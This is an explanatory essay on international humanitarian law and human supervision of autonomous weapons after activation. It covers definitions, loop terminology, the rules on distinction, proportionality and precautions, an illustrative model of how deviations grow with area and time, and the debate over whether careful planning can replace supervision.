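# Human supervision of autonomous weapons after activation

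## Autonomous weapons, human supervision and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Examples include some naval mines, the automatic modes of guns that defend warships against missiles, and certain drones that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly against military hardware and mostly where there are few civilians. International humanitarian law, the law that applies in armed conflict, governs attacks with these weapons as it does attacks with any other. It places duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack.

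Human supervision after activation means that a person, the supervisor, keeps watching the attack and has authority to intervene. The case for it starts with the delay between activation and strike. A commander activates the weapon based on what the staff know at that moment. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored description, which may be minutes or hours later, or even months later for a mine. Without a supervisor, nobody checks again before the weapon fires, even if circumstances have changed.

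### How a target profile triggers a strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This widely shared definition appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. Once activated, the weapon needs no further human action. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. Software, or a mechanism as simple as a fuse, compares the readings with a target profile and triggers the strike if they match. A target profile is a generalised description, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle together with its speed and direction.

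A Cold War mine is a very simple example of the process. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes CAPTOR, a mine the US military fielded in 1979. The plan was to anchor the mine in deep water and activate it. Its upward-looking sonar listened for the sound of a submarine, which surface ships did not match. If it detected a hostile submarine, it would release a homing torpedo. The people who laid the mine would have known what kind of vessel could set it off and roughly where, but not which submarine would do so, on what day, or whether one would come at all.

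If the weapon moves, the user is also uncertain where it will strike. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this uncertainty as the core problem with all autonomous weapons. Because the environment triggers the weapon, the user does not choose or know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

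How much that ignorance matters depends on the target profile. The ICRC compares two cases. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built around the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine. But civilians fleeing in utility trucks could trigger a weapon meant for trucks of the same shape that enemy soldiers have taken over, because the profile describes only the truck, not who is driving it or why.

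A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle sets them off, rather than an operator. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that advises human decision-makers on targets.

### Where the definition is contested

Weapons are hard to classify when a person chooses a group of targets but the weapon selects which of them to hit. The American CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, glides over a concentration of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to select and attack a vehicle. The US Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, while the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions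 among the weapons that match its definition of an autonomous weapon. CNAS explains the American distinction by the order of events. A person chooses the target or group before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon makes that choice after a person activates it.

No treaty defines autonomous weapons, though governments agreed in November 2026 to develop an instrument over two years, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. Governments have a working description from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which met in Geneva. Its *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft that the group later changed, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon can still fit this description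 if a person has set the target's parameters. Otherwise almost no weapon would count as autonomous, since a person always sets those parameters.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told delegates in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. Shortly before the adoption, he stated for the record how the group understood its description, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. He said that a weapon falls within the description if it determines for itself what to strike within a class of targets. He distinguished such a class from a specific group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This distinction is close to the American position. The chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

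### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the supervisor's position relative to a loop, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon must wait for human approval before each strike. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon can run the whole sequence alone while that person watches and can stop it. Someone who can neither approve nor stop a strike after activation is *out of the loop*, as CAPTOR's users would have been.

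Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, which protects US Navy ships, are the usual examples of on-the-loop weapons. Both date from the 1980s and have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. According to CNAS, both can also revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

These labels describe what a person is able to do, but not how much thought goes into it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the US delegation in Geneva as saying that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends exercises little if any judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh therefore separate direct control, such as the power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust that design and testing can justify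 in how the machine performs. A weapon with nobody in or on the loop may still be under a good deal of indirect control. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons is consistent with this distinction. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, as CNAS points out, did not require a person in or on the loop throughout an engagement.

The phrase "a human in the loop after activation" looks like a contradiction, because activation is defined as the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to strike. If a person has to approve every strike, that moment never arrives, and the weapon as its crew are using it is not autonomous. The phrase makes sense only if it refers to something weaker than approval of every strike, and there are two possible meanings.

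One form is a veto, also called on-the-loop supervision, in which the weapon proceeds unless the supervisor stops it. The other, here called referral, lets the weapon strike without approval within its set limits, but requires it to hold fire and pass the case to the supervisor when it meets a situation outside them. Under a version of referral in the 2012 directive, a weapon had to break off or seek further operator input if it could not complete its engagement within the time its commander intended.

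These arrangements differ in practice when the supervisor does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has dropped or because other things on the screen need attention. If every strike needs approval, the strike does not happen, whereas under a veto it goes ahead. Under referral, the result depends on whether the weapon has detected that it is outside its limits, and it can detect only what its sensors measure and its software checks. If a bus pulls up beside a matching target and the system does not check for buses, it will not refer the decision to the supervisor. Referral also needs a communication link. CNAS notes that a data link could have let the missile-launcher hunter consult an operator, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

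The Geneva description is based on what a weapon can do, so an air defence system with an automatic mode would seem to fall within the category that governments have been discussing, even while its crew approve each shot, which means they are not using it autonomously.

### The rules on attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Some states, including Türkiye, have not joined it. The ICRC also regards these rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

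Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack in the legal sense, and the rules on attack apply. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. The ICRC also holds that it begins at activation. Another reading is that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

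**Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52) means that attackers may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 41 forbids attacks on combatants who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a warship qualifies by nature. A hotel qualifies by use while troops are staying in it, but not after they leave, unless it has another military role. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the Protocol requires that it be presumed civilian. Article 51(4) also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including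 attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

**Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b), repeated in Article 57) applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what was expected at the time of the decision, so an attacker can break the rule even if by luck nobody is hurt, and can comply with it even though civilians die. Boulanin and colleagues observe that neither the harm nor the advantage is easy to quantify and that no fixed ratio relates them. Whether harm is excessive is therefore not a measurement that a target profile can use.

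**Precautions in attack** (Article 57) are the practical duties that support the other two rules. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Article 57(2)(b) also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

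Several of these duties depend on the word "feasible". The accepted meaning, which the ICRC takes from later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A crew with live video and plenty of time can check more than a crew under missile attack, so the law requires more of it. Without a limit on this flexibility, a commander could avoid duties by buying faster weapons. The ICRC argues for a limit under which an attacker cannot cite the autonomous weapon itself as the reason a precaution was impossible if another available weapon would have allowed it.

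### How armed forces use these weapons now

An attacker who does not know what the weapon will hit can still obey these rules by limiting what it could hit. According to the ICRC, armed forces largely do so. They typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

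The clearest cases are defensive weapons. A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun, usually on a ship, that shoots at missiles in the last seconds of their approach. An active protection system detects rockets or missiles approaching an armoured vehicle and destroys them before they hit. According to the ICRC, users of both systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. Both also suit the legal rules unusually well. There is no serious doubt that a missile closing on a warship is a military target, and it will remain one. Destroying it has a clear military advantage, and there are few bystanders on the open sea. The target and the advantage are just as clear when an active protection system destroys a missile, but more bystanders may be nearby, because armoured vehicles also drive through inhabited streets.

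The ICRC gives no count of weapons to support its claim that "almost all" operate under human supervision, and its source for the defensive systems is a 2015 working paper. The summary at the front of the same position paper says only that the weapons "often" operate under human supervision. The claim also cannot include mines, which the ICRC classes as autonomous weapons and says militaries have used far less restrictively, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. The evidence supports the conclusion that close supervision is normal for modern defensive systems in settings where the supervisor rarely faces a hard question about civilians. It is a much weaker guide to whether supervision would work where such questions are common.

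Those settings may be changing. The ICRC names four trends: the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, greater autonomy in weapons generally, and use against more kinds of targets and in more situations, including as offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area before they strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, though it identifies no particular weapon or strike. A March 2026 Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, is more cautious, citing concern over AI-assisted *semi-autonomous* weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Whether a weapon is classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether a person approved the strike, which such reports seldom establish.

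Earlier caution about weapons that search for their targets is better documented. The weapon that searched an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. According to CNAS, they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission went on longer.

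## What the commander assumes at activation, and how events depart from it

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon cannot check each strike against the facts at the time, so whether the strikes are lawful depends on a forecast. The staff expect particular targets, few or no civilians near them, a definite gain from destroying them and a weapon that performs as it did in testing. The decision to activate rests on these assumptions, which together are called the *baseline scenario*, a working description rather than a treaty term.

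Boulanin and colleagues call the user's assumptions at activation "planning assumptions" and hold that an attack is lawful only while they remain valid. In a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain that autonomy makes these assumptions matter more because a person can decide to use force further in advance than with older weapons, but has to guess what the circumstances will be when the weapon strikes. The ICRC says that users have a duty at activation to account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" before the strike. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) says that awareness of the weapon and the situation, together with "context control", allows the user to predict what the weapon will do.

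### The parts of a baseline scenario

In an invented example, a commander wants to open a route for aircraft through enemy air defences. The staff activate a loitering munition over a box of 100 square kilometres for one hour. It carries four small warheads, so it can strike up to four times. Its target profile is the radio signal of one type of air-defence radar.

| Part of the baseline | What the staff assume in the radar hunt |
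|---|---|
| Target type | Anything in the box that transmits the signal is an enemy air-defence radar |
| Area | The munition strikes only inside the box |
| Duration | It cannot strike after one hour |
| Number of strikes | Four at most |
| Civilian presence | Farmland with one village in a corner, and nobody close to a radar |
| Military advantage | Each radar destroyed makes the aircraft's route safer that day |
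| Weapon performance | Sensor, navigation and fuses work as they did in tests |
| Enemy behaviour | Crews move their radars and switch them off, but do not put them among civilians or imitate their signals elsewhere |

The commander sets limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, and these hold unless something malfunctions. The commander's beliefs about civilian presence, military advantage and enemy behaviour can be wrong even if the weapon works perfectly. Target type involves both a limit and a belief, because the commander chooses the target profile but can only assume that everything matching it will be a lawful target.

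The commander also makes assumptions about how the weapon will perform, and test results are a weak basis for them. The ICRC notes that hacking, false signals, countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are far less common in peacetime. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict.

The radar hunt is one of the easier cases, because an air-defence radar is military by nature and will normally still be so an hour later. A bridge is a harder case. Boulanin and colleagues argue that, for such a target, whatever fits the profile could not be assumed to remain a military objective throughout the operation unless someone also controlled the surroundings in real time. A house that enemy troops are using poses the same difficulty, because it looks the same from above after they leave.

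Even in the radar hunt, one part of the baseline, the advantage expected from each strike, depends on events outside the box. The ICRC discusses a very similar case, in which loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system. It accepts that the commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the aircraft turn back, that advantage may therefore disappear even though nothing in the box has changed.

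### Deviations and ordinary variation

Competent staff allow for ordinary variation before activation, because radars move, clouds come in and farm trucks cross the target area, and a plan with no tolerance for this would fail within minutes. A deviation is a change or discovery after activation that makes one of the commander's assumptions false in a way that affects whether a strike would be lawful. For example, moving a radar two kilometres across empty fields is ordinary variation, whereas parking it beside a clinic is a deviation.

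A military failure is not necessarily a deviation. If every radar stays silent for the hour, the munition finds nothing and the commander has wasted it, but no strike has become unlawful. A deviation can also exist without any change in the box. If the profile also matches a transmitter that has stood at a civilian airfield for years, the assumption about target type was false from the start, even if nobody discovers this until after activation.

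Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe the general problem as whether a user can reasonably foresee how variation in the intended circumstances might lead to prohibited effects. That is easier if the staff have stated their assumptions precisely. For example, a supervisor with a camera can check "nobody within 200 metres of a radar" but cannot tell when "low civilian presence" has become false. Someone entering that area is only a signal to stop and think, and does not replace the legal judgement about excessive harm.

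### What can change, and who can notice

Six things can change. In the radar hunt they might look like this:

- **Target status:** a crew surrenders beside its radar, which raises a question of distinction.
- **Civilians:** families leaving the village stop to rest next to a radar, which changes the expected harm and so the proportionality of a strike.
- **Military advantage:** headquarters cancels the flight that the strikes were meant to protect.
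- **Surroundings:** a fuel tanker parks near a radar, or dry crops make it likely that a strike would start a fire.
- **Enemy deception:** the enemy puts a transmitter that imitates the radar on the roof of a block of flats.
- **Malfunction:** a navigation fault carries the munition over the edge of the box.

The weapon's sensors can register only a few of these departures from the commander's assumptions. A navigation check might catch the fault at the edge of the box, but a sensor that receives radio signals cannot detect families, a surrendering crew or a tanker. A good decoy is worse, because it produces the reading that triggers a strike. A supervisor with live video could see the families and perhaps the block of flats under the decoy, but would not learn from the video that the flight had been cancelled.

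Some departures from the commander's assumptions are visible only to headquarters. The military-law scholar van den Boogaard, in *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), notes that autonomous weapons operate at the tactical level, while many states want to assess military advantage across an attack as a whole. He argues that armed forces must estimate both advantage and civilian harm at every level of command, which would require a constant flow of data between the weapon and higher headquarters. He acknowledges that an enemy can jam or hack such a network, and that this vulnerability is one reason for developing autonomous weapons. Commanders may therefore most want to use these weapons where headquarters is least able to pass on what it knows.

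A lost link can itself be a deviation, because it removes some of the evidence for a strike. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of an armed drone that normally confirms a target with its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If communications fail, only the classifier is left. The grounds for attacking are then weaker, even if the target is exactly what it seems, and Devitt suggests that the drone may have to withdraw. Unlike most deviations, a lost link is easy for the weapon to detect.

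In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a military building when a warning appears on a data feed that civilians are walking past it. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed and invented the warning, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. The soldier's belief is true only by luck, since the same warning would have appeared if the street had been empty. Devitt uses a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick to explain why the belief is not knowledge: someone who knows a thing would not have believed it if it had been false.

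Staff can use this condition to test a baseline scenario. A morning photograph of the box may still be accurate at activation, but it will look the same after families have arrived. Live video would change, as long as the link holds and nobody has tampered with it. For each assumption, staff can ask which source of information would change if the assumption became false, and whether the person watching that source can reach the weapon in time.

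Deviations also differ in whether the staff could have foreseen them. All six examples above are of foreseeable kinds, since civilians flee from fighting and enemies use decoys, for instance, though nobody could predict when or where they would happen. The commander can prepare for such changes by shrinking the box, adding a check to the software, assigning somebody to watch, or choosing a different weapon. The ICRC expects users to know enough about the sensors to anticipate the effects of darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures, much as the user of a laser-guided bomb must know how a smoke screen affects the laser.

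### How exposure grows with area and time

A larger area, a longer attack and a fast-moving situation all make such changes more likely and more extensive, as the ICRC points out. A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × area × time)

P is the probability of at least one deviation while the weapon is active. The rate is the average number of deviations per square kilometre per hour. Suppose the rate is 0.003 in the radar hunt. This figure and all the others in the calculation are invented.

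The formula comes from dividing the attack into small pieces. Splitting the 100-square-kilometre box into single square kilometres and the hour into minutes gives 6,000 pieces. At the assumed rate, the chance of a deviation in any one piece is 0.00005. The chance that all 6,000 pass without one is 0.99995 raised to the power of 6,000, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one deviation is about 26%.

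The commander could halve both the area and the time, or assign a supervisor. Suppose the supervisor notices four out of five deviations and stops the affected strikes. Deviations then get past the supervisor at a fifth of the original rate.

| Arrangement | Average number of unhandled deviations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, full hour, no supervisor | 0.3 | 26% |
| Half the box for half an hour, no supervisor | 0.075 | 7% |
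| Full box, full hour, with supervisor | 0.06 | 6% |
| Half the box for half an hour, with supervisor | 0.015 | 1.5% |

With these numbers, the tighter limits and the supervisor do about equally well, and adding either one to the other still helps a great deal. The limits need no radio link or human attention, but they give up some of the targets, while a supervisor gives up none. The supervisor's benefit depends entirely on the four-in-five figure, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

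### Where the calculation breaks down

In one respect, P overstates the probability of an unlawful strike, because it includes cases in which families stop beside a radar that never transmits or arrive after the munition has used its last warhead.

In another respect the estimate is too low, because it counts time from activation rather than from the last look at the box. Boulanin and colleagues note that circumstances also vary between the programming of a weapon and its activation. If the staff last looked at the box two hours before the munition became active, their information will be three hours old by the end of the attack, and P rises from 26% to 59%. A fresh look just before activation brings P back to 26% without losing any targets. The flight to the box also adds to the age of the information if nobody is watching the box during that time.

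The formula also assumes a constant rate, although the village is much busier than the fields. If nine-tenths of the expected deviations happen in the 10 square kilometres around the village, excluding that tenth of the box reduces P from 26% to 3%. Excluding a different tenth would make almost no difference. The rate also varies over time, for example when a curfew ends. The attack can raise it too, because after the first explosion people run, rescuers arrive and radar crews change what they are doing.

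The other main assumption is that deviations are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. A column of refugees breaks this assumption by affecting several places at once. If deviations come in groups of five and the average stays at 0.3 per hour, the chance of at least one in a given hour falls to about 6%, but the supervisor then has five problems to handle at once. An enemy can break the assumption deliberately by waiting for the munition to arrive before switching on a decoy. The supervisor's mistakes may not be independent either. If the enemy jams the video link and then starts the decoy, the supervisor cannot see the target area when supervision is most needed, even if the average performance in exercises was good.

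Nobody has measured the true rate, so the percentages mean little. Comparing the arrangements is more reliable, but only while the rate is low. If the rate were ten times higher, as it might be in a town, P would be 95% for the full box and hour, and halving both would only reduce it to 53%. Modest limits therefore help most in places that are already fairly quiet.

### Limiting area, duration and number of strikes

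The ICRC argues that a commander can assess all possible strikes in advance only if strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes. It wants a treaty to limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of attacks with autonomous weapons, and to confine them to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That last condition would require the commander in the radar hunt to at least exclude the village from the box. Boulanin and colleagues are less absolute about places where civilians are concentrated. They say that users there could not foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone, and would have to compensate with tighter limits and real-time supervision.

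States have not agreed on a numerical limit for the time between the legal assessment and the strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that the dominant view among states is that the assessment must be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present. They add that states have yet to say clearly how far a weapon may travel as part of an attack.

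Smaller limits make the munition less likely to find a target. Half the box may contain only one radar, and a crew that transmits for a few minutes each hour may stay silent for the half-hour that the munition is there. A commander could cover the same ground with four shorter flights, each over half the box for half an hour. The total exposure and the 26% chance of a deviation at some point would be the same as before, but the commander could look again between flights, so a deviation in the first half-hour need not affect a strike in the second. This advantage is lost if the staff activate all four flights from the same old photograph.

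A limit on the number of strikes is not part of the formula. It instead caps the damage when the baseline has already failed. If each strike has a 5% chance of meeting a deviation, four independent strikes have about a 19% chance of meeting at least one. But strikes are seldom independent, because a faulty profile that causes one wrong strike will probably cause the next as well.

Van den Boogaard gives two further reasons to consider the strikes together. If one weapon achieves the larger operation's goal, the remaining attacks offer less advantage. Civilian harm can also build up. He imagines a swarm of armed drones in a city, where each strike is proportionate by itself but the fires together cut off every escape route. In the radar hunt, the baseline for the second, third and fourth strikes therefore differs slightly from the baseline for the first. A pause after each strike would let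 the staff revise it.

Limits on numbers have a precedent. According to the ICRC, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The CBU-105, with its 40 small munitions, exceeds that number. Limits on duration date back at least to a 1907 treaty that required naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

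Commanders can also act to make the baseline rate hold, instead of only assuming it will. Users of air-defence systems, for example, warn civilian aircraft and ships by radio to stay out of the area while the weapon is active. Such measures work less well where people live. Boulanin and colleagues recall that armies marked and fenced minefields to keep civilians out, but that this proved ineffective. Most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines in the 1997 Ottawa Treaty.

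### Changes that nobody listed

To estimate a rate, the staff have to list the kinds of event that count as deviations. The estimate omits any kind they didn't think of, however often it happens. The 26% in the example therefore covers only the listed deviations, and the true probability of any deviation is higher by an unknown amount.

Programmers, like commanders, cannot foresee everything. According to Boulanin and colleagues, autonomous systems cannot adapt to novel situations that the programmer did not plan for. Some weapons have fail-safes that deactivate them, cancel the mission or destroy the weapon in such situations. But a fail-safe needs a measurable sign that something is wrong, such as an expired timer or a position outside the permitted area. Suppose villagers use an abandoned radar vehicle for its generator, and switching on the power also starts the transmitter. Nobody planned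 for this, but every reading is normal, so the fail-safe would not trigger and the munition would strike.

Better sensors and software could reduce the number of surprises after activation. Devitt imagines a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. For most of the history of long-range weapons, she writes, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because the attackers did their best with what they knew. She asks whether a projectile that could abort or change course on new information would be preferable, and suggests that preventing the harm seems just. Her example supports building more capable weapons, but only to prevent harms that the designers have taught the software to recognise. A child entering a building is a harm they could foresee.

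Letting a weapon's software keep learning after activation creates another problem, even if it might seem to get round this restriction. The ICRC warns that such a weapon may apply force in circumstances and in a manner that its user did not foresee. The weapon's own behaviour is then another part of the baseline that can change during the attack.

Limits on area and time offer some protection even against unlisted changes. If such changes are spread evenly over the area and period, halving both removes about three-quarters of them, although nobody knows how many there were. A supervisor who sees villagers around the radar vehicle may also realise that something is wrong without having a rule for it, and Boulanin and colleagues want a human supervisor in most foreseeable combat scenarios for this reason. The supervisor's contribution is harder to estimate, because the four-in-five figure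 could at best come from exercises, which test supervisors only on the surprises that somebody thought to include.

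## Whether the law requires human judgement after activation

A supervisor may catch changes that nobody listed, but it does not follow that the law requires one. The Dutch government and several military lawyers have argued that a commander who plans an autonomous attack carefully enough has already done what the rules on attack demand. On this view, supervision after activation is an optional safeguard, and a commander who goes without it breaks no rule. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

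1. The rules on attack bind people, in particular those who plan or decide on an attack. They do not require the weapon itself to judge anything.
2. When these people activate the weapon, they can judge the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out.
3. By limiting the attack, they can keep foreseeable changes between activation and strike within safe bounds.
4. Therefore, once they have done this, the law does not require anyone to exercise judgement after activation.

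### The case for relying on planning

Early critics of autonomous weapons argued that a machine could not obey the law because it could not tell a civilian from a soldier or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, replies that no rule requires a weapon to do either. The rules concern results, so it makes no legal difference whether an attack complies because of the weapon's abilities or the way people use it. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians might therefore be lawful where there are none. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I offers some support, since its main list of precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

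The Dutch version is called the "wider loop". In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, who criticise it, describe it as the view that commanders exercise human control at the planning stage. This loop starts long before a sensor detects anything, so someone who is out of the loop in the usual military sense may still have shaped almost everything about the attack.

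Roorda uses NATO's 2008 targeting doctrine as the model for such planning. Member governments, sitting in the North Atlantic Council, approve broad sets of targets, such as military supplies or electric power, and a joint force commander turns their aims into military goals. The work then has six phases. Staff analyse the commander's goals, then identify, check and rank targets. They work out which weapons could achieve the desired effect and assign one to each target. The assigned unit plans and carries out the mission, and finally staff assess the results, which may lead to another attack. Every phase includes legal checks. The unit planning the mission, for instance, considers civilians' daily movements, the time of day and how far fragments will fly.

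This work leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, the last moment at which a person can influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogramme in flight, it is the last point at which they can feasibly do so. For a weapon that searches an area for enemy tanks without further human involvement, it is the launch. Every weapon has such a moment, and on this account an autonomous weapon differs only in that it reaches it sooner.

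The person who makes the central decision needs to know the present situation, how the weapon is likely to perform, how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If doubt remains, that person should postpone or cancel the attack, or reduce the doubt by planning. Roorda's planning options include tighter limits on area and time, targets that look unlike anything civilian, a cordon and a warning. He also notes that, paradoxically, a careful commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly, because its behaviour may be harder to predict.

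Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, explain how software can apply judgements that planners made earlier. Before launch, a person sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm, or for doubt about what a target is. During the attack, the weapon compares its sensor readings with the threshold and breaks off or requests guidance from an operator if they exceed it. This comparison is arithmetic. People make the legal judgement when they choose the threshold and send the weapon into a particular place, which Schmitt and Thurnher call the decisive juncture. They also doubt that armed forces will keep people in the loop for long, because enemies can jam the link to an operator and combat may become too fast for a person to follow.

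Devitt proposed a formal version in a 2023 chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*. Patients can write an advance care directive, which records what treatment they would accept if they later lost the ability to decide. An *advance control directive* would similarly record what a commander authorises a weapon to do in future circumstances. Devitt intends it for operations that are too fast for human reactions or too slow for anyone to keep concentrating on. The commander would deliberate without time pressure and remain responsible for the results.

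Two differences weaken the medical comparison. A patient consents on their own behalf, but the people most at risk from a wrong strike have not consented. An advance care directive is also normally read by someone, such as a doctor or a relative, who can see when the patient's situation is not the one it was written for. When a weapon applies a control directive by itself, nobody is there to make that check.

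### Gaps in the planning argument

The planning argument succeeds against the claim that an autonomous weapon is unlawful simply because it cannot make legal judgements. But the process it relies on depends partly on decisions made after launch. NATO doctrine separates *deliberate* targeting, in which staff already know of a specific target and have checked it, from *dynamic* targeting, in which they have approved only a type of target and a unit then finds an example. Roorda says that in dynamic targeting the unit must collect more data about what it has found, and somebody with authority must approve the attack. A weapon that searches for tanks or radars does dynamic targeting without this step. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the wider loop is somewhat relevant to deliberate targeting, but call it largely unhelpful for such targets of opportunity.

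Roorda could answer that the step adds little if the whole target type is safe to attack. That may be true of air-defence radars in farmland, but it is much less likely to be true of trucks, where the additional data might reveal who is inside.

The claim that planners can bound foreseeable change also weakens with time. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the longer it is since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon whose settings rely on a study of daily life in the target area, which may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. They also imagine operators remotely adjusting a weapon's thresholds during an attack after learning from intelligence that displaced civilians are nearby. Both points are consistent with a rule that planning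 is enough for short attacks in stable places, but not with a rule that it is always enough.

The argument has a more basic gap between its premises and its conclusion. NATO doctrine, as Roorda quotes it, judges a decision by what was reasonable at the time, not by hindsight. This protects a commander from blame if villagers start up an abandoned radar vehicle that nobody had reason to think about. But suppose an officer learns about the villagers while the munition is still searching. The commander's earlier decision remains reasonable, but that does not settle what the officer has to do now.

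### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The duty starts when new facts come to light, so nobody can discharge it in advance by planning well. The ICRC argues in its position paper that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend continues.

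Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds, whereas the preceding list of precautions expressly applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets the rule as applying to planners too, but primarily to those who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that a supposed barracks is a school. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend an attack. This reading clearly covers a supervisor with a working link to the weapon and permission to use it, and a commander who can order the supervisor to act. If a weapon has no link, the rule may bind nobody once the weapon is active.

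The phrase "becomes apparent" raises a similar difficulty, because something has to become apparent to someone. On a narrow reading, the duty begins only when a responsible person notices the problem, so an attacker could avoid it by not looking. On a broader reading, it begins when a reasonable person in that position would have noticed the problem from the information available. The broader reading fits better with the rest of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and with NATO's doctrine, under which wilful blindness is no excuse. The ICRC adds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If so, an attacker who could easily have watched the target area is not excused by having seen nothing.

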